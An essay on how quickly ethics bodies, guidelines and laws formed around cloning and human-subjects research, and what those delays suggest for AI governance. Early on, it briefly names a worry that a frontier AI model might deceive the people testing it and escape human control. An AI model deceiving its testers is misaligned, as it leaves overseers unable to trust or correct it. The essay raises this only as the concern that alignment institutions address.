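# How fast ethics institutions formed around earlier biotechnologies, and what that predicts for AI

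## What counts as a capability, a trigger and an institution

Bioethics is the study of ethical, legal and social issues in the life sciences and health care. Its questions include whether a patient has really agreed to an experiment, who should get a scarce organ, and what scientists may do with a human embryo. According to The Hastings Center's *Bioethics Timeline*, a chronology by a US bioethics research institute, most scholars date the field's modern form to the late 1960s. Doctors had argued about ethics long before that, but in the following decades governments, hospitals and universities began setting up standing commissions to study new techniques and standing committees to approve individual experiments.

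Similar institutions are now forming around artificial intelligence. Judging whether they are arriving sooner or later than they did in biomedicine requires choosing which dates to compare, and that choice can shift the answer by years.

AI has two types of such institutions. An AI ethics institution deals with the effects of AI in use, such as whether a hiring program turns down women more often than equally qualified men, or who answers for a wrong medical recommendation. An alignment institution deals with whether advanced AI does what its makers intend and stays under human control. It usually focuses on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and a typical worry is that such a model might deceive the people who test it. One law or company office can do both jobs. The two types may still form at different speeds, because AI in use harms particular people who can complain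 and sue, while part of what alignment researchers fear is a loss of control that has not happened.

### Four kinds of institution

"Institution" covers written rules as well as bodies of people. Institutions differ in force, meaning roughly what happens to someone who ignores them.

The lowest level is the guideline, which is written advice on conduct that no law compels anyone to follow. The best-known example is the Nuremberg Code, ten principles for research on people, starting with the subject's voluntary consent. The American judges who tried Nazi doctors for their experiments on prisoners laid it down in 1947. In 1964 the World Medical Association issued the Declaration of Helsinki, its advice to doctors who do clinical research. A doctor who disregarded either document might lose the respect of colleagues, but neither carried a penalty of its own.

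An advisory commission is a small step up from a guideline. A government or other authority appoints it to study a question and recommend policy, but it has no power to enforce its recommendations. Some commissions have had more influence than others. When Congress created the National Commission on research subjects in 1974, it required the health secretary to accept the recommendations or publish reasons for refusing them. Governments also appoint commissions for mixed motives. *The Spectrum of Societal Responses* (Institute of Medicine, 1995) lists nineteen purposes that ethics bodies serve, including education and the search for consensus, but also "to be a lightning rod for public concern" and "to justify the expenditure of money". A commission's founding date does not show which of these motives lay behind it.

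A review board is a committee that must approve individual projects before they start. In US research on people, it is called an institutional review board, or IRB. A review board is usually part of the university or hospital whose staff want to do the work. A researcher planning a drug trial, for example, submits the plan to the board, which weighs the risks and reads the consent form. The trial cannot enrol anyone until the board approves it.

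The strongest kind of institution is the binding rule, meaning a statute, regulation or funding condition that carries a penalty for breach. In 1962, for instance, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment, which requires tests of a drug's safety and efficacy before it can be marketed. Funding conditions are weaker than statutes and regulations because they apply only to people who take the money, and not to privately financed laboratories.

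This is a ranking of legal force. A guideline that everyone follows may well change more than a statute that nobody enforces.

### Two delays and five kinds of trigger

The capability date is the day on which someone first publicly shows that a new technical power works. The trigger is the event that moves people to create an institution. Two delays follow, each ending on the day the institution arrives: the capability delay starts from the capability date, and the trigger delay starts from the trigger. With C for the capability date, T for the trigger and I for the institution,

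capability delay = I − C = (T − C) + (I − T).

The last term, the trigger delay, is the time people took to respond after the trigger. The term before it is the time the technology existed before the trigger. A country can therefore be slow overall but respond quickly, for example by waiting fifteen years for a scandal and then legislating within a year. A forecast about AI has to treat this case differently from a slow response, because the forecast then depends on predicting the scandal.

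Triggers come in five kinds, one of which is harm to people. The 1962 drug law was a response to thalidomide, a nausea remedy linked to missing or malformed limbs in about 8,000 infants. Most of those infants were born in Europe, and Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug for the American market. A front-page story in the *Washington Post* was still enough to move Congress, so harm in one country can trigger a law in another.

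Another kind of trigger is the exposure of a past abuse, rather than the abuse itself, because nobody can respond to an abuse they have not heard of. Between 1946 and 1948, US government researchers deliberately infected people with syphilis and gonorrhoea in studies that involved more than 1,300 Guatemalan soldiers, prisoners and mental patients. The records lay in the archives until 2010, so counting from 1946 would measure how long the studies stayed secret rather than how fast institutions form.

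A trigger may also be a warning from an insider. In 1962 the British physician Maurice Pappworth published an article on experiments that his fellow doctors were doing without proper consent. Public surprise at an announcement can also be a trigger, even when there is no victim or wrongdoer. The last kind of trigger is a funding decision. While Congress was debating the Human Genome Project, the fifteen-year effort to read all human DNA, its first director at the National Institutes of Health, James Watson, committed at least 3 percent of his centre's budget to the project's ethical, legal and social implications. *Public Policy and Bioethics*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the ethical role this created as unprecedented for government-sponsored research. The capability delay is negative in this case because the institution was funded years before anyone had a complete human genome.

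Assigning a trigger takes judgement. Thalidomide was a harm, but Congress learned of it through a newspaper exposé. Even the Institute of Medicine wrote only that scandal "apparently" convinced Congress to create the 1974 commission.

### Dolly the sheep

The cloning of Dolly the sheep is a convenient test of these definitions because nearly every date is on record. Ian Wilmut and colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland used a technique called somatic cell nuclear transfer. They took the nucleus, which holds most of a cell's DNA, from a cell of an adult sheep and put it into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. The egg developed into an embryo and then a lamb, a genetic twin born years after the adult. Biologists had worked with nuclei from embryos and fetuses for over forty years, but nobody had fully succeeded with an adult cell in a mammal. The same steps with a human egg,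 followed by implantation in a womb, might produce a cloned child.

Dolly was born on 5 July 1996, and *The Observer* broke the story on 23 February 1997. On 24 February President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a standing body of eighteen members, to report within ninety days. About a week later, by the commission's account, he barred federal money for cloning human beings; the FDA dates the order to 7 March. The commission delivered *Cloning Human Beings* (1997) on 9 June, 105 days after the request, and Clinton sent Congress a draft bill the same day.

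Despite this pace, the commissioners agreed only that trying to create a child by cloning was morally unacceptable at that time, because it would expose the fetus and the child to unacceptable risks. They could not settle the ethical questions beyond safety. People who opposed cloning outright feared that a cloned child would have a weaker sense of being an individual, that parents would come to treat children as objects, and that the practice would lead to a form of eugenics. These concerns conflicted with the freedom to decide how to have children and the freedom of scientific inquiry. Some religious thinkers called cloning intrinsically immoral, while others were willing to allow it in some circumstances under strict regulation.

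If a safe method would remove the objection, a ban should lapse as the science improves. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission left open whether it would, and asked for a federal prohibition with a sunset clause so that Congress would have to review the ban after three to five years. In the meantime, it wanted private clinics and laboratories to hold off voluntarily.

Congress never passed the bill. In 2003 the House of Representatives approved a wider ban, on cloning embryos for research as well as cloning children, but it stalled in the Senate. There is still no federal statute against human cloning. The FDA's *Therapeutic Cloning and Genome Modification*, which was still online in August 2026, describes nuclear transfer as legal because federal law has not addressed it. However, the FDA told researchers in 2001 that it had authority over attempts to clone a person and that they would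 have to go through its approval process first. Several states also have their own laws. The New Atlantis' *Appendix* on state cloning laws counted seven states in 2015 that clearly banned cloning both children and research embryos, and ten that banned only cloning children. In March 2025 Alabama Political Reporter's *This Alabama state representative wants to outlaw human cloning* covered a new bill to make human cloning a felony in Alabama.

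Other governments acted at very different times. Argentina banned human cloning by presidential decree on 7 March 1997, twelve days after the *Observer* story. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that then had forty member states, wrote a treaty prohibiting the cloning of human beings, the *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998). It opened for signature on 12 January 1998 and entered into force on 1 March 2001. Nineteen countries signed on the first day, as a minister told the UK Parliament, but Britain could not because it had not signed the parent convention. A British health department spokeswoman told Jeremy Laurance of *The Independent* that UK law already prohibited human reproductive cloning. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 also prohibited it. The United Nations General Assembly approved a non-binding declaration against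 human cloning in March 2005, after four years of debate.

| Event that stops the clock | Date | Time from Dolly's birth | Time from the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton creates the US commission | 3 October 1995 | 9 months before | almost 17 months before |
| Argentine decree | 7 March 1997 | 8 months | 12 days |
| US commission's report | 9 June 1997 | 11 months | 3½ months |
| European protocol opens for signature | 12 January 1998 | 18 months | almost 11 months |
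| European protocol enters into force | 1 March 2001 | 4 years 8 months | 4 years |
| UN declaration | March 2005 | 8 years 8 months | 8 years |
| US federal statute | none by December 2026 | no end | no end |

So a single case can yield a delay of about four months, about eleven months, or a delay that never ends. Eleven months is both the time from the birth to the American report and the time from the news to the European protocol, so two historians could publish the same figure but mean different events.

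By the definition above, the capability date for Dolly is 23 February 1997, because that is when outsiders could first have responded. That is also the trigger date, so the two delays are equal. Neither delay includes the seven and a half months between Dolly's birth and the news. AI has a similar gap, because companies train and test models before they announce them.

The first row of the table is an awkward case because the 105 days are the time an existing commission took to produce a report, which is much easier than creating a new body. Clinton had created the National Bioethics Advisory Commission sixteen months before Dolly became public knowledge, and it had held its first meeting in October 1996, according to a Clinton White House summary. The commission later wrote in its annual report that public "excitement, fear, concern, and awe" over Dolly had put its original agenda on hold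 for months.

A later trigger also makes the American response harder to time. In December 1997 Richard Seed, a physicist, declared that he would clone human beings for childless couples, although he offered no proof that he could. Between January and March 1998, state legislators proposed 40 bills against human cloning in 22 states, by the Guttmacher Institute's count. They acted about a year after Dolly was announced, but within weeks of Seed's declaration.

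The timing also depends on which capability the rules are about. The date for cloning a mammal is 1997, but nobody has yet cloned a person, as *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (Lin, 2026) confirms. If we count from human cloning, every ban in the table came early. Alignment institutions raise the same difficulty, since we can time them from the first impressive model or from a loss of control that they exist to prevent.

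### Comparing like with like

A comparison between biomedicine and AI has to use the same kind of institution, the same starting event and the same end event for both. Timing AI by the principles that companies publish and biomedicine by its statutes will make AI look early, and doing the reverse will make it look late, but only because of the mismatched measures, not because of anything about AI.

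Weaker kinds of institution don't always come first, so adding a few years can't correct a comparison between different kinds. For cloning, Argentina's binding rule took twelve days and the UN's guideline took eight years. The country matters as well. China added a criminal penalty for implanting cloned embryos to its code in 2021, twenty-four years after Dolly, and the US Congress has yet to act. It would be fairer to compare one government's advisory commission with another's. The American commission had its instructions the day after the news, while in Japan, according to *Mitochondrial replacement by genome transfer in human oocytes*, a government bioethics committee set up its cloning subcommittee in 1998.

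A historian who starts from existing commissions and laws and works backwards to their causes will miss the cases in which no institution appeared, such as a scandal that led to nothing or a bill that failed. Suppose five technologies each needed a law, three got one after one, two and three years, and the other two still have none after thirty. The average delay for the laws that exist is two years. The median for all five technologies is three years, and no one can compute their average because two of the delays have not ended. Statisticians call such cases censored, and leaving them out makes institutions seem to form faster and more reliably than they do.

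Some institutions have a founding date but never give any advice. In 1985 Congress authorised a Biomedical Ethics Board with an expert advisory committee under it. Disputes over abortion delayed the appointments for more than three years. The committee met twice, issued no reports and lost its mandate in 1990. It counts as a 1985 institution if dated by its authorising statute, but as a delay with no end date, like the federal cloning ban, if dated by its first advice.

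## Why institutions are expected to arrive late, and who disputes it

The abortion dispute that ended the Biomedical Ethics Board had little to do with how fast biology was advancing, but most theories of why institutions arrive late start from the speed of technology.

### Cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn proposed the theory of cultural lag in 1922. He separated material things, such as machines and factories, from the "adaptive culture" of customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to them. He argued that in modern societies the material things usually change first. The old laws then fit the new conditions badly, and people suffer until the laws catch up. He thought a society could adapt in advance, but only with a very high degree of planning and prediction.

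Ogburn's main test case was industrial accidents in the United States. In a farming economy with simple tools, few workers got hurt, and those who did could sue a negligent employer. Factories and railways multiplied the injuries. Meanwhile, judges developed three defences for employers: the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, had been careless himself, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. Workmen's compensation laws replaced the lawsuits with almost automatic payments. No state had such a law in force before 1910, but 42 of the 48 states had one by January 1922. Ogburn judged that the country had needed these laws since some time between 1850 and 1870, and he put the lag at about half a century. If the accident rates of the 1910s also held from 1870 to 1910, about 300,000 men died in industrial accidents during that period.

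Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884, so the idea was already available. Ogburn blamed other obstacles, such as the fact that most state legislatures met only every two years, and that the change was needed by one class but had to be made and paid for by society as a whole.

The weak point is the lag's start date. Statutes give the end date, but Ogburn had to judge for himself when compensation had become necessary. *Cultural lag* was heavily criticized for this kind of subjectivity, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of its reception. It stayed popular anyway, partly because it let social scientists take sides on social issues while appearing to measure something. A capability delay has a firmer start date, but that date doesn't show that anyone needed an institution then.

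Germany and the United States were both industrial countries with similar machines, but they acted more than twenty-five years apart, so the machines alone can't explain the length of the American delay.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Ogburn could see in hindsight which law the factories had required, but in 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, asked what people can do without hindsight. Genus and Stirling set out his argument in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). While a technology is young, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once they can see the harms, "control has become costly and slow" because so much else depends on the technology. The early ignorance is hard to fix with more study because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a young technology is still changing and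 its effects only become evident as people deploy it widely.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) separates and questions the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. Roughly, the dilemma holds only if a technology passes through its stages in order, knowledge of its effects comes late, and the power to change it shrinks along the way. Any of these conditions can fail. For example, governments objected to cloned children before anyone had cloned a person, so at least some of the relevant knowledge came early in that case.

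Collingridge thought control was possible, and he advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct, and to keep alternatives available. His warning signs that a technology would be hard to correct were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. By these signs, a fertility clinic is much easier to correct than a nuclear power station, one of his own cases. Frontier AI is mixed, because its data centres are huge and expensive, but a company can switch off a model that it runs itself, though it can't recall one that it has published for download.

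Genus and Stirling also report that some critics think Collingridge separated technology from society too sharply, and that there is a useful middle period in which outsiders can still influence a design. He also never explained who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people would have a say. Both objections matter more for how to respond to the dilemma than for whether institutions arrive late.

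### The pacing problem

The pacing problem adds the claim that oversight falls further behind technology over time. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant argues that computing power, DNA sequencing and several other technologies have improved exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. If both trends continue, some technologies will be left under obsolete rules and others under none.

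One of Marchant's examples is American air pollution law. Congress tied the deadlines and duties of polluted areas to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a change in it. But the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review the standard periodically, and updating it would make those provisions absurd.

Ogburn described a lag, and Marchant argues that it is growing. Growth is harder to establish than the lag itself, because transistor counts and the speed of Congress have no common unit. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) illustrates a growing lag for AI with an exponential curve for capability and a straight line for oversight, but the figure is conceptual and not based on measured delays.

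The word "growing" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the delay lasts more years or that the technology advances further during the delay. Suppose a law takes two years to arrive. A technology that doubles in power every two years doubles once before the law takes effect, while one that doubles every six months doubles four times and becomes sixteen times as powerful. Finding no increase in the delay in years therefore refutes only the first version of the pacing problem.

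Marchant warned in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) against passing twenty-year statutes for a technology nobody yet understands, because "they'll be obsolete in six months". His remedies include faster rule-making, scheduled reviews, broad principles in place of detailed rules, and sunset clauses like the one the US cloning commission requested.

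### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists start from the fact that legislators always face more problems than they have time for. The age of a problem is therefore a poor guide to when they will deal with it. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described three processes that run largely independently. People come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the political mood shifts with elections and public opinion. A law becomes likely when someone joins all three. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window, and he thought it usually closed quickly.

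The American drug law of 1962 fits his account well. Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced a drug bill in 1961, aimed largely at high prices, and it was in trouble when the thalidomide story broke in July 1962. President Kennedy signed a revised version in October. Congress could act in under three months because a bill already existed. But the bill's main new requirement was that companies prove their drugs worked, while the problem with thalidomide was safety, which the old law already covered. A proposal can get through a window because it is ready, even though it may not be the one the disaster called for.

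Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines the events that open such windows. It defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests greater harm to come, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and officials at about the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 is a standard example. Congress had argued over oil spill liability for more than a decade before the spill, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act seventeen months afterward.

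Unlike cultural lag, this theory explains why a large number of deaths can draw little national attention. By one estimate, industrial accidents killed about 25,000 Americans in 1913, far more than most disasters do. But most of them died one at a time or in small groups, at thousands of workplaces, so few of the deaths made national news.

Almost every law has some disaster in the years before it, so hindsight can make disasters look more decisive than they were. Birkland reduced this problem by starting from events (earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents) and then looking at what followed. Such an event is not enough to predict a law, because the response depended heavily on whether an organised group was ready to use it. Earthquakes had a network of scientists and engineers who pressed Congress for action, while hurricanes had no comparable group.

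### Objections to the story of lagging law

Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study the relations between science and politics, object to the idea that science moves first and law must catch up. Accepting this idea lets the scientists who make a discovery also decide which of its consequences are problems and when the public should start to worry. The standard example is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where molecular biologists agreed on safety precautions for splicing DNA. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, summarise the critique and extend it to AI. Hurlbut thinks the public should work out together what it wants from a technology, and that it should not be shaped only by the people who stand to profit. He and Jasanoff have proposed new global institutions to bring a wider range of views into the discussion.

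Paul Berg, who helped to organise Asilomar, thought it succeeded because it was narrow. The participants concentrated on plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. A debate about what genetic engineering was for might have gone on for years without producing any laboratory precautions. But when many of the organisers met again twenty-five years later, with ethicists and lawyers, the group agreed that the original model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinion had become too polarised for consensus, and commercial interests had undermined the case for letting scientists govern themselves.

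This critique can be right even if the measured delay is long. But it gives a reason to be suspicious of short delays, because a small group of insiders can write a guideline quickly by leaving out the people who would disagree.

Some historians and sociologists of science instead attribute the timing of ethics bodies to governments' need to control research and keep the public's trust. In the United States, research scandals in the 1960s led people to doubt that scientists should judge the ethics of their own experiments. In Europe, the European Commission created a six-member group of advisers on the ethics of biotechnology in 1991, eighteen years after biologists first cloned spliced DNA in bacteria. That date is easier to explain by politics than by any technical advance. The European Community was turning from an economic union into a political one, many citizens distrusted its plans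 for agricultural biotechnology, and member states disagreed about genetic engineering. An ethics group let the Commission address moral questions that national governments usually reserved for themselves.

The US Congress had similar reasons for creating its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. Members wanted scientific advice to match the president's. A Republican Congress closed the office in 1995, although technology was still advancing.

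The reply is that distrust still depends on the technology, since Europeans could not have objected to genetically modified crops if nobody had been able to make them. Perhaps the technology sets the earliest date at which an institution is likely to form, with politics determining how much later it does. If so, the technology's speed still matters, but it is a poor predictor of when any particular institution will form.

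Lateness may also be deliberate. Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021), in *Good governance as a response to discontents*, analysed 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018 and found much more enthusiasm for ethics codes than for regulation. The documents often warned that regulation might stifle innovation, or that AI was too uncertain or too hard to define to regulate, but they rarely raised the same doubts about codes. The paper cites scholars who think companies promote codes to give policymakers a reason to delay binding rules.

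The same pattern would appear if codes were easier to write and agree on, and Ulnicane and colleagues accept that political and technical differences partly explain it. Better evidence would be a bill that legislators dropped or postponed because a code existed.

### The case for waiting

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, accepts that law moves more slowly than AI but denies that governments should always hurry to close the gap. He borrows the idea of a real option from finance. If a firm can build a factory now or next year, the option to wait is valuable because the firm will know more about demand next year. A regulator has a similar option and gives it up by acting.

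A small example shows what the argument needs. Suppose a technology has an even chance of being harmful. A permanent rule would bring a benefit of 10 if it is harmful and a loss of 8 if it is harmless. The expected value of acting now is

½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1.

Now suppose regulators wait a year, find out which it is, and act only if the technology is harmful. If the harm during that year costs 2, waiting is worth

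½ × (10 − 2) = 4.

Waiting is better in this example, but only because of two of the numbers. If the year's harm were greater than 8, acting now would be better. If the rule expired after a year, so that a mistaken one meant a loss of only 2, acting now would be worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 2 = 4, the same as waiting. The argument for waiting is strongest when rules are hard to repeal and the harms are modest, and weakest when the harms are irreversible. For existential risks, Rinehart argues that detection matters more than prevention, but detection helps only if it leaves enough time to act.

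In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes a broader case for restraint. He describes a cycle of wonder, then fear, then legislation, from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT. He argues that legislators can't gather the scattered and fast-changing knowledge that good technical rules require, that large companies shape the rules in their own favour, and that agencies find old rules hard to update. He would rather let judges apply the general law of fraud, negligence and contract case by case. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* similarly criticises the European Union, arguing that no one can write "future-proof" rules for a technology whose properties can't be predicted.

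Ogburn's factories are a difficult case for Dickinson because injured workers relied on general law. Judges adapted it to the machine age, but largely in employers' favor. In New York in the 1900s, after the state had reformed its liability law, insurers paid out in about one of every eight injuries reported to them.

The other reply concerns lock-in. Andrew Askland argues, in the introduction to the volume edited by Marchant and colleagues, that once other systems depend on a technology, the law may be unable to replace it even with an obviously better design. Dickinson argues that early regulation can also cause lock-in, by fixing whatever design was current when the legislators voted. Both happen, and which is worse depends on whether the rule or the technology is harder to reverse in a given case.

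Dickinson and Rinehart have a point about measurement. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents that bear on AI, so measuring the delay up to the first AI-specific statute will overstate how long people went without any legal protection.

### A simulation of earlier and faster rules

Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, tried to quantify the effects of delay. He compared starting regulation earlier with shortening its rollout. He called the latter greater "enforcement efficiency", which is misleading because it has nothing to do with inspections or penalties.

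Kim represented both the technology and the rules by S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1. With t in years since the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the technology's spread is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.386(t − 1))).

The number 1.386 is ln 2 divided by 0.5, and it comes from an estimate that the computing power used to train AI doubles every six months. The coverage of the rules is

R(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2 ln 9 / D)(t − L − D/2))).

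L is the time before the rules start, when coverage is about 10 percent, and D is the time they take to go from 10 to 90 percent. Kim took both from the EU AI Act, which entered into force after 1.67 years and was due to apply generally two years later. The total burden is the area between the curves wherever technology is ahead:

H = ∫ max(S(t) − R(t), 0) dt, over fifteen years.

| Scenario | L (years) | D (years) | Rules reach half coverage | Burden H | Reduction |
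|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.67 | 2 | 2.67 years | 1.51 | |
| Start a year earlier | 0.67 | 2 | 1.67 years | 0.54 | 64.2% |
| Halve the rollout | 1.67 | 1 | 2.17 years | 1.05 | 30.3% |

Starting earlier looks about twice as effective as speeding up the rollout almost entirely because of how Kim set up the curves, so the simulation isn't independent evidence that timing matters more. The rules reach half coverage at L + D/2. Taking a year off the starting delay, L, moves the whole curve a year earlier, while taking a year off the rollout time, D, moves its midpoint only six months earlier. By the same equations, starting six months earlier cuts the burden by about 33 percent, nearly the same as halving the rollout time.

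Other assumptions push in the same direction. Kim assumed that growth in computing power turns fully into effects on society, so in the model the technology reaches 80 percent of its eventual spread within two years of ChatGPT's release. The model also treats mistaken or premature rules as harmless, so Rinehart's option to wait can never have any value in it. And L starts with ChatGPT's release, although the European Commission proposed the AI Act nineteen months earlier.

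Kim acknowledges some of this and describes the figures as illustrations of structure rather than predictions. He still recommends that governments put out guidelines quickly instead of waiting for a perfect law. The model can't support that advice because it uses the same curve for all rules, whether they are guidelines or statutes. Ulnicane and colleagues cite critics who believe early guidelines delay binding law. If those critics are right, following Kim's advice could increase the burden.

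### Predictions about delays and triggers

- Cultural lag: capability delays are nearly always positive, and they run to decades where the people harmed have little political power. Many cases of rules arriving before the technology would count against it.
- Collingridge's dilemma: early institutions misjudge the harms, and late ones face resistance from everyone who has come to depend on the technology. The trouble is worst with large, expensive systems.
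- The pacing problem: for the same kind of institution, capability delays get longer from one decade to the next, either in years or in doublings of the technology.
- Focusing events: trigger delays are short, especially where a proposal is ready, but the wait for a trigger can last almost any length of time. Gradual harms wait longest.
- Jasanoff and Hurlbut's critique: the fastest institutions are guidelines that scientists or companies write for themselves, and they deal mainly with technical risks.
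- Government control and public trust: dates follow scandals and political conflicts, so countries with the same technology act at very different times.
- Deliberate delay: binding rules come later where an industry has already adopted guidelines.
- The value of waiting: legislators amend or repeal early rules more often than late ones.

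## Experiments on patients, dialysis and transplants

Doctors have always tried treatments without knowing whether they would work, so research on patients has no capability date, and we can measure delays only from when people learned of an abuse. It is still a good test of the theories about late institutions, because abuses came to light several times before Congress passed a general law on research. After the Second World War the US government paid for far more medical research than before, and more of it aimed to produce knowledge rather than to help the person undergoing it. Dialysis and heart transplants are easier to date. They forced doctors to decide who should get a scarce treatment, and when a patient on a breathing machine was already dead.

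### The Nuremberg Code and the first review boards

Before 1950 no American statute dealt specifically with research on people. Frankel (1972), in *The Public Health Service Guidelines Governing Research Involving Human Subjects*, found only malpractice cases, in which judges tended to treat an experiment as a careless departure from accepted practice. But in 1935 a Michigan court accepted that medicine needs some experiments, and allowed them as long as the patient knew and agreed and the doctor didn't stray too far from the usual methods.

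The Nuremberg Code of August 1947 provided for no outside oversight of researchers. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that the code made investigators alone responsible for obtaining consent and deciding whether their research was ethical. Many American doctors also seem to have read the code as a verdict on Nazi crimes that had little to do with their own work. Stevens (2014), in *The History of Bioethics*, quotes the law professor Jay Katz, who wrote that the code "was relegated to history almost as soon as it was born".

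Group review began at a single government hospital, the Clinical Center in Maryland, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) opened for research in 1953. The opening prompted NIH to issue procedures for the hospital's research projects on 17 November of that year. A committee had to examine every project that used healthy volunteers, most of whom belonged to religious groups and took part as a service to their faith. A project on sick patients went to the committee only if someone referred it as unusually dangerous or far from accepted practice. NIH officials thought that an administrative body should not intrude between doctor and patient, so sick patients had less protection than healthy volunteers.

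Universities and hospitals that did research with NIH grants had no such procedures to follow. In the late 1950s NIH considered making them follow the Nuremberg Code or something like it, but gave up because nobody could write one code to fit every kind of experiment. In January 1960 it paid a Boston University institute to find out what researchers were doing. The institute surveyed 86 departments of medicine in 1962, and 52 replied. Nine had a written procedure, but only two of the nine procedures applied to clinical research in general. Sixteen departments used special consent forms. Departments with procedures or forms were probably more likely to reply, so these safeguards may have been even less common than the survey suggests. According to the National Academies' *Preserving Public Trust* (2001), NIH had been asking institutions to set up systems for protecting subjects, and few had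 done so.

The Declaration of Helsinki followed in June 1964, and in July Britain's Medical Research Council published a statement that also asked researchers to obtain real consent. Neither required anyone but the researcher to approve a project.

### The rule of 1966

By then Congress had made one binding rule about consent. The drug law that followed thalidomide required doctors to get consent from anyone who took an experimental drug, unless they judged this impractical or bad for the patient. The law didn't cover surgery or other research without drugs, but the debate over it made NIH officials doubt their own procedures.

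James Shannon, who directed NIH from 1955 to 1968, also worried about surgeons. One at a university hospital had transplanted an animal's kidney into a patient without consulting anybody else there. The transplant failed, and Shannon thought it had never been likely to help the patient or teach anyone anything. In late 1963 NIH began discussing its responsibility for such experiments, and Shannon asked an official named Robert Livingston to study the matter.

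A scandal overtook the study. In July 1963 Chester Southam, a cancer researcher, and Emanuel Mandel, the medical director of the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, arranged for patients there to be injected with cancer cells. The patients knew that the injections were experimental, but the doctors didn't tell them what the injections contained. The Public Health Service, NIH's parent agency, had helped to pay for the work. *Science* reported on the case in February 1964, and New York's licensing authorities later found both men guilty of fraud or deceit and of unprofessional conduct, and put them on probation for a year. The Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* records that the American Association for Cancer Research still elected Southam vice president in 1967. He became president the next year.

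Livingston's report of November 1964 advised NIH against setting standards itself, because they might "inhibit, delay, or distort" research. Shannon found this wholly unsatisfactory. He took his own proposal to an advisory council in September 1965, where one participant warned that if the cancer case went to court, the Public Health Service would "look pretty bad by not having any system". The council agreed on a resolution in December, and the Surgeon General turned it into a rule on 8 February 1966.

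Under the rule, the Public Health Service would give grants for research on people only if a committee of the researcher's colleagues reviewed the project first. The committee had to consider the subjects' rights and welfare, the method of obtaining consent, and the risks and possible benefits. This binding rule spread review boards from one hospital to the whole country. It came two years after *Science* reported the injections and about two and a half years after they took place.

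Shannon recalled little opposition. The main objections came from behavioural scientists, some of whose experiments work only if the subjects don't know what is being tested. The rule was probably easy to accept because it set out who should judge a project and left the standards largely to them. One council member later explained that national standards would have been either too vague to apply or too specific to fit such varied research. The drawback was that scientists judged their own colleagues, which Jasanoff and Hurlbut's critique would lead us to expect from an institution that formed fairly quickly.

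Historians often begin the story with Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist. On 16 June 1966 he published an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* describing 22 ethically dubious experiments, in many of which the patients had never had the risks properly explained to them. The article can't have triggered the Public Health Service rule, which was already four months old, although Beecher had raised the same issues in a 1959 book that NIH officials knew. Frankel's account is good evidence on this point because he used dated memos and a transcript of the council's meeting, and he finished before the Tuskegee scandal changed how people told this history. However, much of the rest of his account comes from interviews with the officials who made the rule, and they had an interest in showing that they had acted on their own initiative.

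### Tuskegee and the National Research Act

The 1966 rule applied to institutions that took grants, so it did not cover a study that the Public Health Service's own doctors had been running around Tuskegee, Alabama, since 1932. The doctors followed about 600 Black men, roughly 400 of whom had syphilis, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. They deceived the men about the study's purpose and continued to withhold treatment after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s.

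The doctors had been publishing their results since 1936, so none of this was secret within medicine. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service, objected to his superiors in 1966. In 1969 a panel of experts reviewed the study and let it continue. After almost six years in which his private warning had achieved nothing, Buxtun gave documents to a journalist. The Associated Press broke the story on 25 July 1972, and it led to a statute in under two years.

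Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings in 1973 on the Tuskegee study and on research in prisons and state mental institutions. The health department proposed regulations on 9 October 1973, before Congress had legislated. The following month, the National Institutes of Health notice *Protection of Human Subjects* (1973) announced that a study group had drafted special protections for children, prisoners and people in mental institutions. The department issued its general regulations on 30 May 1974, and President Nixon signed the National Research Act on 12 July 1974, just under two years after the Tuskegee study was exposed.

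The act required institutions with Public Health Service grants to have review boards, as the 1966 rule already did. As with the 1962 drug law, Congress passed the proposal that was ready. The act also created the National Commission, an advisory body of three physicians, two psychologists, three lawyers, two professors of ethics and a civic leader. It produced ten reports in four years. The best known, the *Belmont Report*, was published in the Federal Register in April 1979 and sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who can't. Beneficence means avoiding harm and trying to do good. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits, an obvious question after Tuskegee.

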